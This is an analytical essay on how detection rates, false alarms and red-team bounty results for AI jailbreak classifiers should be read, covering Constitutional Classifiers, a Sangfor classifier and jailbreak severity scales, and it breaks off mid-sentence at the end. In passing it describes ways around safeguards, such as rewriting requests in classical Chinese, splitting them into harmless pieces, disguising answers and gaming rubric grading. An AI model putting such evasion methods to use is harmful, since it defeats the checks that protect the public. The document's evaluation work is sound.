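An attacker's knowledge, feedback and budget depend partly on how the developer responds to flags. If the system closes the account after 40 questions instead of visibly blocking any of them, the attacker learns only that something in those 40 questions led to the closure. However, the attacker also receives answers that blocking would have withheld.

Testers sometimes get far more feedback than real attackers would. Before launching ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI showed the UK institute its monitors' reasoning and its policy text. Over four rounds of attacking and patching, the institute found seven universal attacks. An ordinary user might have needed much longer to find any of them.

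Account bans limit the number of attempts. Suppose a system blocks every request it flags and closes an account after five flags. At a detection rate of 95%, the retry formula implies that an attacker has a 23% chance of getting anything through from one account. They would need between four and five accounts on average to get one success, or about 20 at a detection rate of 99%. Opening that many may take only an evening if each account requires just an email address, but it is much harder if each requires proof of identity. Account bans and identity checks can therefore make an attack harder without any change to the classifier.

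With GPT-5, OpenAI began asking companies that build products on its models to attach an identifier to each user, so that it can ban one person instead of cutting off everyone who uses the product. It may also require those companies to provide identity or payment information.

Honest users can hit the same limits. At the 4.5% false-positive rate from the earlier invented example, someone who asks 50 security questions a day would reach five flags in a little over two days. OpenAI calls account enforcement a coarse tool for this kind of work. Depending on the case, it may put a GPT-5.5 user under extra monitoring, block more of their requests or invite them to apply for trusted access before it considers a ban.

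Trusted access also changes which requests should be labeled as violations. A request to build a chain of exploits may be acceptable from a security professional whose identity OpenAI has verified and forbidden from anyone else, so any report of a detection rate should state which group the rate covers. Attackers also gain a new target, because a stolen account with trusted access has fewer restrictions.

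### How a detection rate goes out of date

A detection rate can go out of date even if the classifier stays the same. The developer may change its policy, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology rules, or put the classifier in front of a different model.

For GPT-5, OpenAI reprinted the 96.0% and 83.8% from ChatGPT Agent and explained that it hadn't retested the monitors because they were the same. But the monitors read the model's answers as well as users' prompts, and GPT-5's answers are different because OpenAI trained it to give safe, partial answers to some requests that a model might otherwise refuse. This may leave the monitors with more borderline cases. The red-team results are some evidence that they still worked well.

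Traffic changes too. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) follows a classifier run by Sangfor, a Chinese security company that employs some of the researchers. The original version went live on 30 March 2026, and between April and June Sangfor had to update it for 15 new kinds of threat.

The company had largely automated the updates. Once staff confirm a threat and supply at least 30 examples, language models write about 4,000 training items, half of them harmless. The system keeps every item that the current classifier gets wrong or classifies with low confidence, adds some of the easy ones, and trains a new version on the data kept from all rounds. It deploys the new version if F1 is at least 0.95 on the new threat and hasn't fallen by more than 0.05 on any earlier one. The process met this standard for 14 of the 15 threats. It failed twice on the other,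 an attack in a less widely used language, and staff then took over.

Ming and colleagues give detailed results for six of the threats. Three are disguises, such as rewriting a request in classical Chinese, and three are new kinds of harmful content, such as false claims about which country owns a territory. The original version had F1 scores between 0.22 and 0.84 on these six threats, and the final version scored between 0.96 and 0.99. On six public benchmarks, scores changed by at most about 0.03, so a developer who tracked only those benchmarks would hardly have noticed the original weakness or the improvement.

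A detection rate alone can hide a failure as well. The table shows the original version and the version trained for each threat.

| Threat | Detection rate, before | Detection rate, after | False-positive rate, before | False-positive rate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with gambling | 42.6% | 98.9% | 17.8% | 1.5% |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 97.4% | 97.7% | 66.9% | 1.7% |

The original classifier caught nearly all harmful role play because it flagged most role play, including the harmless kind. The update fixed the overflagging with almost no change in the detection rate.

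These figures may overstate the improvements. According to the paper, the researchers built the test sets from harmful requests that the classifier had missed and harmless ones it had wrongly flagged, plus some harmless items written by staff. That description can't be entirely right, since the original version caught 97.4% of the harmful role play. But if the researchers chose many of the items because the classifier had got them wrong, the "before" figures understate how well it worked on live traffic.

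Ming and colleagues also tested the classifier on three sets of attacks based on other researchers' work, none of which they had used for training. These sets contain only harmful items, so there can be no false positives, and the detection rate follows directly from the reported F1:

detection rate = F1 / (2 − F1)

| Attack set | F1, original | F1, final | Detection rate, original | Detection rate, final |
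|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese (CC-BOS) | 0.75 | 0.94 | 60% | 89% |
| Role play (DeepInception) | 0.82 | 0.97 | 70% | 94% |
| Symbolic logic (LogicBreak) | 0.71 | 0.92 | 56% | 86% |

The final version is better, but it still misses about one in seven of the symbolic-logic attacks, which is easy to overlook given an F1 of 0.92.

An update for one threat can weaken detection of another. When Sangfor trained the classifier to recognise false territorial claims, detection of symbolic-logic attacks fell from about 64% to 55%. The deployment check couldn't prevent this because it covered only threats the company had already dealt with. Detection recovered a few rounds later, when Sangfor trained the classifier on symbolic-logic attacks.

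Each update took 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did most of the work. Both ranges are measured from when staff begin to confirm the threat, so they exclude the time the threat was in live traffic before anyone noticed it. If that time was three weeks, the faster process would shorten the total exposure from at most 25 days to about 22.

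## One system measured in several ways: Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has tested its Constitutional Classifiers with paid red-teamers, synthetic attacks, a public contest and live traffic. The published results include no universal jailbreaks, one universal jailbreak, over 95% of attacks refused, and refusal figures of 44%, 0.38% and 0.05%. They differ mostly because the classifier versions, attackers and thresholds differed.

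### Training from written rules

The name comes from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what a classifier should block and allow. The version for chemical weapons lists harmful topics, such as obtaining restricted chemicals and scaling up production, and harmless ones, such as household products, school chemistry and the chemistry of baking.

Sharma and colleagues gave these lists to a language model that had not been trained to refuse, and it wrote requests and answers for each topic. They removed accidental refusals, then made more examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They added ordinary harmless text from contractors and trained the classifiers on all of it.

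Without the examples from the harmless list, the classifiers caught far fewer attacks. This is probably because Sharma and colleagues compared classifiers at a fixed false-positive rate, and a classifier that flags school chemistry as weapons chemistry needs a higher threshold to stay within that rate.

The policy also counts any attempt to teach the model a cipher as harmful, whatever the message contains. Flagging a child who invents a secret code with the chatbot therefore counts as a correct detection, though most people would call it a false alarm.

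### Eight measurements

The first four rows of this table describe tests from the 2025 paper and the public contest. The last four come from the 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues.

| Version | Test | Attacker | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | Ten forbidden questions, for a bounty | 183 active red-teamers who could adapt | Strict: about 44% of Claude.ai traffic refused | No universal jailbreak |
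| 2025 prototype | Replayed prompts from that bounty | Fixed | Same | Success fell from about 14% to 0.5% |
| Updated 2025 version, chemical weapons only | Synthetic jailbreaks | Fixed | Highest detection within set false-positive limits | Success fell from 86% to 4.4%; refusals rose 0.38 points |
| Public demonstration, February 2025 | Eight questions on chemical weapons | 339 participants who passed at least one | Not stated | Four passed all eight, one with a universal jailbreak |
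| Rebuilt "last generation" | Eight questions, for a bounty | Red-teamers who could adapt | 0.1% refusals on WildChat | 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries |
| Exchange classifier | Same | Same | 0.1% refusals on WildChat | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | Four questions replaced, new bounties | Same, with practice questions | Second stage alone: 0.1% on WildChat | 5 in 569,000 |
| Production system | As for the cascade | As for the cascade | Not stated; flagged 0.05% of live traffic | 1 in 198,000 |

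### No universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours

For the first test, Anthropic invited 405 people to a programme run through HackerOne, a company that organises bug bounties. About 183 of them counted as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times. Participants knew how the system was built and could earn up to $15,000. For most of the programme, they could resubmit a report once after learning which of their answers had passed.

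"Over 3,000 hours" comes from the low end of an estimate. Sharma and colleagues put the total at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They calculated it from usage logs and calibrated it against the hours reported by 69 participants, who may have overstated them.

None of the 85 valid reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Nine reports answered more than six questions at that level. No report matched the unguarded model's detail on more than five questions, and the most successful participant matched it on six across all their reports.

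The claim of no universal jailbreak depends partly on the pass mark. Cunningham and colleagues later classed an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight questions at half detail. The attacks in all nine reports got answers to more than five-eighths of the questions, so they would probably have counted as high-risk vulnerabilities.

The choice of questions also affected the results. Four reports answered the hardest question at half detail, and more than 30 answered the easiest. With ten questions like the easiest, testers might have found a universal jailbreak, and with ten like the hardest, the system might have looked nearly unbreakable.

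The largest qualification is the prototype's 44% refusal rate. Anthropic prioritized robustness when it built the prototype and set its thresholds, and it acknowledges that the result was impractical. The test is evidence that classifiers can resist skilled people for thousands of hours if a developer accepts very many false alarms.

### Who decides that an answer is harmful

The pass marks come from rubrics. A language model writes each rubric by reading several answers from an unguarded model and listing the main topics they cover. Another model then counts how many of those topics appear in a red-teamer's answer.

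In the bounty, an answer passed if it covered at least half as many topics as the average unguarded answer. The synthetic tests required only a quarter as many, with a minimum of two, but another model also had to confirm that the answer addressed the original question. Suppose the average unguarded answer covers eight topics. A red-teamer's answer would need to cover four to pass, while an answer in the synthetic tests would need to cover two and be confirmed by the other model. An answer could therefore pass one test and fail the other.

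Sharma and colleagues argue that the best red-teamers mostly exploited the grading rather than defeating the classifiers. Some replaced the forbidden question with a harmless one that used similar vocabulary, and others asked for extremely long answers that were bound to mention some of the right topics. In the restaurant example, a customer who asked for general advice on fish sauces could get an answer that mentioned anchovies, sugar and vinegar. That answer might score well on a rubric, but the customer still wouldn't have the recipe for the house sauce.

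This is plausible, and the researchers found many such answers when they read the high-scoring reports. But they were judging attacks on their own company's product, and the paper includes only two of the reports. The participants also had little reason to look for better answers, because the bounty paid in full for answers with only half the detail, while someone who wanted the information might have kept going.

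Rubrics can also make the opposite error, because an answer that gives only the one step an attacker was missing would score badly. Sharma and colleagues accept that their grading may have produced errors in both directions, so the number of reports that passed is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the number that would have helped an attacker.

### The 128-token fault

One bounty report at first looked like a universal jailbreak. Anthropic investigated and found that a fault in the deployment had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens, or very roughly 100 words, after the output classifier flagged an answer.

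Sharma and colleagues don't count this as a weakness in the classifier. That is reasonable for a detection rate, because the classifier had flagged the answer, but harder to defend for an attack success rate, because the attacker still received the text. "No universal jailbreak" is therefore a claim about the classifiers, and it's less clearly true of the system participants were attacking. Cunningham and colleagues later warned that infrastructure bugs can act as effective jailbreaks and recommended testing the whole system end to end.

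A classifier that stops an answer as soon as it detects harm may already have let harmful text through. Sharma and colleagues checked for this in 10,000 answers to synthetic attacks, of which the updated system blocked 96.70%. They cut each answer caught by the output classifier at the point where the classifier would have stopped it, then used a language model to judge whether the text before the cut was harmful. Of these shortened answers, 117 were rated harmful. If those count as successful attacks, the share of attacks stopped in time falls from 96.7% to 95.5%.

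### The classifiers' share of the 95%

For the synthetic test, Sharma and colleagues built a version that needed less compute and had a much longer list of harmless content. They made the attacks by combining published jailbreak techniques, methods from internal red teaming, and changes to the text such as translation. They kept only the prompts that got a harmful answer from a model that wasn't trained to refuse.

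Without classifiers, 86% of the attacks succeeded against Claude. With them, 4.4% did. The reduction as a share of the original successes is

(86 − 4.4) / 86 = 94.9%

The whole system stopped 95.6% of attacks (100 minus 4.4), and the classifiers stopped 94.9% of the attacks that would have succeeded without them. These figures are close because Claude stopped few of the attacks by itself. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the result as blocking 95% of attacks that might otherwise get past Claude's safety training, which is a fair reading of the 94.9%.

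The test's difficulty is hard to judge, partly because Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in their jailbreak dataset, subject to limits on false positives. If that dataset included the attacks used for the final result, the 4.4% figure makes the classifiers look slightly better than they are, though the effect should be small because only two thresholds were chosen.

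"Constitutional Classifiers" also reports detection rates on attacks that used techniques held out from training. The output classifiers caught a larger share of these than of attacks that used familiar techniques. One likely reason is that the new attacks damaged the model's answers, so the answers looked more suspicious. Attacks that are new to a classifier aren't necessarily harder for it to catch.

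### Replaying the bounty

The replay test used a random 10% of the queries from the bounty. It shows what each layer of the prototype adds.

| System | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Model with no training to refuse | about 16% |
| Claude with its usual training | about 14% |
| Claude with an input classifier | 2% |
| Claude with input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

The 14% figures from the two tests measure opposite outcomes. Claude without classifiers stopped 14% of attacks in the synthetic test, while 14% of attacks succeeded against it in the replay.

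A success rate of 0.5% sounds about nine times better than 4.4%, but most of that difference has nothing to do with the classifiers. Even the model with no training to refuse gave a passing answer to only 16% of the replayed prompts. The red-teamers had often changed the meaning of the question to get it past the classifiers, so the answer was no longer what the rubric was looking for. Relative to Claude alone, the classifiers reduced the success rate by

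(14 − 0.5) / 14 = 96.4%

This is close to the 94.9% from the synthetic test. In both sets, the classifiers stopped about 19 out of 20 attacks that would otherwise have worked, even though the raw success rates were very different.

Sharma and colleagues also replayed the prompts against an improved version of the prototype. This version had an even lower attack success rate and refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic. They caution that no red-teamer had targeted it. Someone who had learned what worked against the prototype would have had to start again, which the replay did not allow.

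### Refusals outside the average conversation

The 0.38-point rise in refusals amounts to about 19 more refusals in a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. Anthropic reported that the increase wasn't statistically significant. The sample was too small to rule out chance, so the result is only weak evidence that the classifiers don't increase refusals.

The classifiers had a larger effect on chemistry. In 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, Sharma and colleagues found that Claude refused 3.6% by itself and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. On chemistry questions from standard exams, the false-positive rate rose with difficulty, from 1.5% on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, to 26.05% on the graduate-level questions in GPQA.

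Larger classifiers had lower false-positive rates on these questions at the same level of robustness. Sharma and colleagues take this as evidence that the classifiers lacked the knowledge to tell advanced chemistry from weapons chemistry. If they are right, chemists should trigger fewer false alarms as the underlying models improve.

### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could try to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's final results, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying, in more than 300,000 chats. Four got answers to all eight questions. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline one, because part of the answer had to be supplied to get past the last question.

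Early coverage gives a different result. The Decoder (2025), covering a 9 February announcement, reported that one person had passed all eight levels but that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Both statements were correct at the time, but Anthropic's update four days later replaced them.

The 339 participants are only those who passed at least one question. In total, 13,960 users tried, across more than 800,000 chats and over 10,000 hours. Four successes are 1.2% of the smaller group and about 0.03% of the larger one. Anthropic used the smaller group because it wanted people with some skill at jailbreaking. That is reasonable, but because passing a question is itself a result of the test, this choice also excludes any skilled people whom the classifiers stopped on every question.

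Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. If the demonstration had ended then, Anthropic could have reported that the system had resisted every attempt. Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day, which may have attracted better attackers or persuaded people to continue.

Anthropic points out that real attackers would have a harder time. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was good enough, whereas someone making a weapon would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although on a live service it could have patched them and investigated users who kept triggering them.

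The grader refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and about 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic calculated that 0.26% of all grading results would have been different on a second run. It regraded the work of the two participants who had passed seven questions but not the eighth.

The demonstration's one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours and the bounty's none in 4,720 are compatible with the same underlying rate. If attackers found one every 3,700 hours on average, a 4,720-hour programme would still have a 28% chance of finding none (e^(−4,720/3,700)). The systems and questions also differed, so the demonstration did not necessarily expose a weakness the bounty had missed.

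In 2026, Anthropic wrote that a bug bounty for the first generation of Constitutional Classifiers had produced one universal jailbreak. This conflated the 2025 bounty, which had produced none, with the demonstration, which had produced one.

### How the 2026 systems set their thresholds

Cunningham and colleagues first looked for attacks that the older design missed. Some split a request into harmless-looking pieces that the model put back together. Others disguised the answer, which is why the newer designs use an exchange classifier.

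To compare the designs fairly, the researchers gave them the same false-alarm rate. They set the thresholds of the rebuilt last-generation system and the exchange classifier so that each refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, the collection of real chats.

The cascade needed a threshold for each stage. The first stage flags about 10% of traffic and passes it to the second, so Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold to catch the vast majority of attacks from earlier red teaming. The second stage would flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations if it saw them all, so the cascade flags at most 0.1% of them.

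In the production system, where a probe is the first stage, the average of the two scores is weighted slightly towards the probe:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining the probe and the classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 recorded red-team exchanges, their scores were less correlated than those of two ordinary classifiers, and the combination let through fewer attacks than either alone. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the ordinary classifiers, even when all of them were set to a 0.1% flag rate on WildChat.

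### Why the old system has two refusal rates

Anthropic's 2026 announcement says that the new system's refusal rate of 0.05% is 87% lower than the original's. The calculation uses the 0.38% from 2025 as the baseline:

(0.38 − 0.05) / 0.38 = 87%

But Cunningham and colleagues also report refusal rates on production traffic for the systems they compared, and the rate for the "last generation" is only 0.073%.

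| System | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|
| Last generation | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% |
| Production system | 0.050% |

The 0.38% and 0.073% figures come from two versions of the same basic design. The 2025 version covered only chemical weapons, protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet and used looser limits on false positives, including 5% on single-turn WildChat queries. The rebuilt version covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, protected Claude 3.7 Sonnet and used the 0.1% threshold.

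The measurement methods also differed. The older figure is the increase in refusals on 5,000 sampled conversations, and the newer one is the share of production queries refused in the first week after deployment. Chance may also have contributed to the gap. Anthropic reported that the 0.38-point increase can't be distinguished from zero, so it can't be distinguished from 0.073 points either.

The new production system's refusal rate is 32% lower than 0.073% but 32% higher than the exchange classifier's. Its main advantage over the exchange classifier is that it needs only about one-fortieth of the computing power.

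The 0.05% is the share of all traffic that the system flagged, although Anthropic describes it as a refusal rate "on harmless queries". The false-positive rate is probably at or just below 0.05%, so the mistake makes the system look slightly worse than it is.

### Vulnerabilities per query

Cunningham and colleagues compare systems that received different amounts of red teaming by their high-risk vulnerability discovery rate, which is the number of high-risk vulnerabilities found divided by the number of red-teaming queries. A lower rate is better. The paper and Anthropic's announcement each call this a "detection rate" once, which is unfortunate because a higher detection rate is better for a classifier.

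The rate fell from 18.7 per million queries for the last generation to 5.1 for the production system. With so few discoveries, chance could have a large effect. A standard way to allow for this is to treat the number of discoveries as a Poisson variable, which describes counts of rare, independent events. If the expected number is λ, the probability of finding exactly *k* is

P(*k*) = e^(−λ) λ^*k* / *k*!

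The 95% interval runs from the λ at which finding *k* or more would have a probability of 2.5% to the λ at which finding *k* or fewer would. For the production system's single discovery, the upper limit solves

e^(−λ) (1 + λ) = 0.025

which gives λ = 5.57. Dividing by 198,000 queries gives 28.1 per million. The same method gives the other intervals.

| System | Found | Queries | Rate per million | 95% interval |
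|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

The intervals for the last generation and the production system overlap from 10.0 to 28.1. Two systems can differ even when their intervals overlap, so a direct comparison is useful. The two systems had 14 discoveries between them, and the production system received 22% of their combined queries. If both were equally vulnerable, the production system would have had one discovery or none about 15% of the time. This is weak evidence of improvement.

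The evidence is stronger for the newer designs as a group. They had 8 discoveries in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the last generation. If the rates were equal, a result at least this favourable to the newer designs would happen about 4.5% of the time. Grouping the designs after seeing the results weakens this evidence, but the difference fits the reason for expecting exchange classifiers to work better.

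Real discoveries aren't independent, either. Someone who finds one jailbreak can often find a variation, and a few skilled people may make most of the discoveries. Both effects make the true uncertainty larger than these intervals show.

### The test changed along with the system

Before testing the cascade, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the replaced questions and their rubrics for practice. It raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid more for universal attacks and less for partial ones. Participants no longer had to use credits for their queries.

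These changes could move the discovery rate in either direction. Practice questions should help attackers. Lower rewards for partial attacks might discourage people from reporting a jailbreak that worked on six of the eight questions, which would still have counted as a high-risk vulnerability. Free queries could make people less careful, and more poor attempts would lower the rate without improving the classifier.

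Cunningham and colleagues counted only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to try to exclude people who were using the free access for other purposes. This seems sensible, but it would also exclude queries from an attacker who rarely triggered the classifiers.

The comparison between the last generation and the exchange classifier is cleaner because both came before the changes. The exchange classifier's rate was less than half the last generation's, but it is based on two discoveries. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, the exchange classifier would have done at least this well about 25% of the time.

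### The universal jailbreaks outside the bounty

Bounty participants found four jailbreaks that got the last-generation system to answer all eight questions at half the full level of detail, and one that did so on the exchange classifier system. They reported spending an average of 27 hours finding each of the first four and 100 hours finding the one for the exchange classifier. On the cascade, no attack in the bounty produced answers to all eight questions with detail similar to an unguarded model's.

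According to a footnote in the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, although it took substantial effort and automated tools. So the bounty participants had missed an existing weakness despite making 569,000 queries.

This gives readers evidence about how good the search was, which failed searches usually lack. The production system went through the same kind of bounty with about a third as many queries (198,000, over an estimated 1,736 hours). Nobody found a jailbreak that got all eight questions answered at half detail. But at the previous generation's rate of four such jailbreaks in 695,000 queries, a test of that size would find none about 32% of the time.

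The production system may well be harder to break than the cascade. Its only high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, the longest time to a first discovery for any of the four systems. But its bounty result can't rule out a universal jailbreak like the one the outside experts found in the cascade.

### Which claim each number supports

| Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| No universal jailbreak in the 2025 bounty | About 183 people failed to break fully a version that refused 44% of traffic |
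| 86% to 4.4% | Classifiers removed about 95% of successes on a fixed set of chemical-weapons attacks |
| 14% to 0.5% | Classifiers removed about 96% of successes when old attacks were replayed without adaptation |
| One universal jailbreak in the demonstration | Someone with instant feedback could break one version within a week |
| 0.05% of traffic flagged | False alarms are rare for the average user; says nothing about misses |
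| 1 vulnerability in 198,000 queries | Bounty participants rarely broke the production system, but it may be no safer than the last generation |

Only the prototype has all three published measurements: a result from adaptive red teaming, an attack success rate on fixed prompts, and a refusal rate on live traffic. However, it was too strict to deploy. For the production system, Cunningham and colleagues report a red-teaming result and a flag rate but no attack success rate on a fixed test. The nearest equivalent they give is from an experiment with a probe on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4. The well-known 95% comes from the updated 2025 version, so it can't be combined with the 0.05% to describe one classifier.

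## From a detection rate to a claim about risk

People often treat a single percentage as proof that a system is safe. When Meta released its model Muse Spark in April 2026, it claimed a 98% refusal rate for bioweapons, according to *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026). A reader could easily conclude that Muse Spark would be almost no help to someone making a weapon, but that takes several premises that the figure doesn't supply. For a classifier that detected 95% of the harmful items in a test, they are:

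1. The test's labels match the harm that the developer wants to prevent.
2. The attacks in the test resemble those of real attackers.
3. The deployed classifier runs at the threshold used in the test.
4. The system in the test is the one that people use.
5. The remaining misses are tolerable.

The conclusion is that the deployed system is acceptably safe.

Without premises 1 to 4, we have no reason to expect the classifier to detect 95% of harmful requests on the live service. Even if that rate is correct, it doesn't show that the system is safe enough without premise 5. A system can still be safe when a premise is false, for instance because the model knows too little to help anyone, but the 95% detection rate is then not the reason it is safe.

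### Evidence for the first four premises

To support its labels, a developer can have outside specialists label a sample of the test without seeing the classifier's verdicts, and publish how often their labels differ from its own. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a similar disagreement. Shortly after the launch of Claude Fable 5, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, and Anthropic replied that this wasn't a real jailbreak.

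A shared definition of harm would help. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* introduces a benchmark with three graded domains of biological risk and a taxonomy for each. The benchmark measures whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers safe ones. Developers that use it can at least compare results on the same labels, although a refusal may come from the model rather than a classifier.

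Evidence about attackers has to come partly from real misuse. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. If the reports are right, a test that uses only plain requests leaves out some of the most dangerous users. A developer would also need results from adaptive tests for each kind of attacker in its threat model.

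The simplest evidence about the threshold is a dated record of every change, with the false-positive rate before and after. Such a record would show, for instance, that a detection rate from Fable 5's launch predates the August change to its biology classifier.

Testers can support premise 4 by attacking the system through the interface customers use, with the same tools attached. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends testing an AI agent together with its tools, including whether someone can interrupt a failed action or recover from it. It also notes that monitoring and output screening become unenforceable once a developer releases a model's weights. Anyone can then run the model without its classifier, so no detection rate supports premise 4 for all of the model's users.

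### Why misses need weights

A developer can't avoid the fifth premise by eliminating misses. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof, published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev of NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. As described, the proof establishes that a successful prompt exists, but not how long an attacker would need to find it or how much harm it would do. Whether the misses are tolerable depends on both.

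*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) combines probability and harm in the usual way, by adding up all the routes an attack could take:

expected harm = Σ P(ℓ) × H(ℓ)

Here P(ℓ) is the probability that an attack succeeds by route ℓ, and H(ℓ) is the harm a successful attack by that route would do. Two classifiers with the same detection rate can let through very different amounts of harm. In this invented example, each misses 500 of 10,000 harmful requests.

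| Harm from one miss | Misses by classifier A | Misses by classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 499 | 490 |
| 100 units | 1 | 9 |
| 100,000 units | 0 | 1 |
| Total harm | 599 units | 101,390 units |

Both classifiers detect 95% of harmful requests, but B's misses do about 169 times as much harm, nearly all of it from one request.

Someone also has to decide how much harm is acceptable. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on their safety practices, found that the companies' published safety frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. If a company never states a limit, outsiders can't check whether its classifier's misses stay within it. Existing minimum standards don't fill this gap. FAR.AI, for example, says a system can meet its minimum standard without being secure.

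### Anthropic's severity scale

Estimating harm in units is rarely possible, so some companies rate jailbreaks in broad bands instead. In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. The rating depends on four axes:

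- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences. The score is lower if an expert has to pick out the few good answers from many bad ones.
- *Breadth* is how many different targets and tasks the jailbreak works on. A jailbreak that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
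- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and prompting skill it takes to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score, and one that takes months of specialist work gets zero.

The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, the level is CJS-0 whatever the other scores would have been. Anthropic can raise the provisional level but can't lower it. It might raise the level if one output is dangerous enough by itself, if there is no quick fix, or if combining the jailbreak with another makes it much worse.

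Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports examples of Anthropic's ratings. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour for many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, while a harmless database-attack example like those in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

Adding the scores makes sense if each axis works like a logarithm, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the quantities behind them:

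log(*a* × *b* × *c* × *d*) = log *a* + log *b* + log *c* + log *d*

A jailbreak that is ten times as useful to an attacker and ten times as easy to find would then be a hundred times as serious. A capability gain of zero needs a special rule because multiplying by zero gives zero, while adding zero leaves the other scores in place. The sum is accurate, though, only if an extra point multiplies the risk by the same factor on every axis. Anthropic calls the scale logarithmic only "in spirit", so the levels can help a company decide what to fix first, but they can't be used as amounts of harm in the expected-harm formula.

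### The same behaviour at two dates

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that was disclosed in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model at that time to find the flaw, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have rated as severe because it would have given attackers something new and very dangerous. If someone jailbreaks a model to find Log4Shell today, the model does the same thing, but the jailbreak rates CJS-0 because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero.

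Severity-weighted results can therefore improve while the classifier stays the same. Suppose a test finds ten jailbreaks that rate above CJS-0, and a year later public tools can do everything that six of them made possible. Only four would still rate above CJS-0. The jailbreaks would add less to what attackers can do, but the developer would deserve no credit for that. A severity rating needs a date and a list of the tools that the assessor compared the jailbreak with.

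By the same reasoning, the jailbreak in Amazon's report on Fable 5 would probably rate CJS-0, because Anthropic found that weaker models could produce the same results. Anthropic drafted the scale, ran those comparisons and had a great deal to gain from this result. That is a good reason to have someone else apply the scale, even if the rating is correct.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In November 2026 it released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework, which also covers cyber jailbreaks and has four ratings. Tom's Hardware describes the highest and lowest ratings in each framework.

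| Rating | 0 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools or models | Similar to the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyber activity, with no redesign |
| Ease of deployment | A skilled person has to steer the model | A novice can get an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Requires heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

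Capability gain and scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. The framework combines them into a final rating from low to critical. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

The two proposals are very similar, and both measure capability gain against whatever else is available at the time, but they differ in how much that gain counts. On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak with a small gain can reach a higher level if it is broad, easy to use and public. In the Forum's framework, the capability gain sets a floor and a ceiling for the rest, so high scores on other factors can compensate less for a small gain.

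The Forum's top ratings also lose some information. A jailbreak that works for two unrelated kinds of attack gets the same score for scope as one that works for twenty. Fully removing the safeguards from a moderately capable model could get the same score for capability gain as removing them from a far more capable one, if both models are better than existing tools.

Including other AI models in the baseline creates a more serious problem. Suppose five companies' models could all write the same dangerous program once jailbroken. Each company could rate its own jailbreak as adding zero capability, because attackers could use the other four models. If all five fixed the problem, attackers would lose the capability altogether, but no company would have a high rating as a reason to start. The moving baseline is sensible for estimating how much one company's miss adds to the risk, but not for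 deciding what the industry as a whole should fix.

It is possible to rate jailbreaks without a baseline. The AI security company behind 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores them out of 10:

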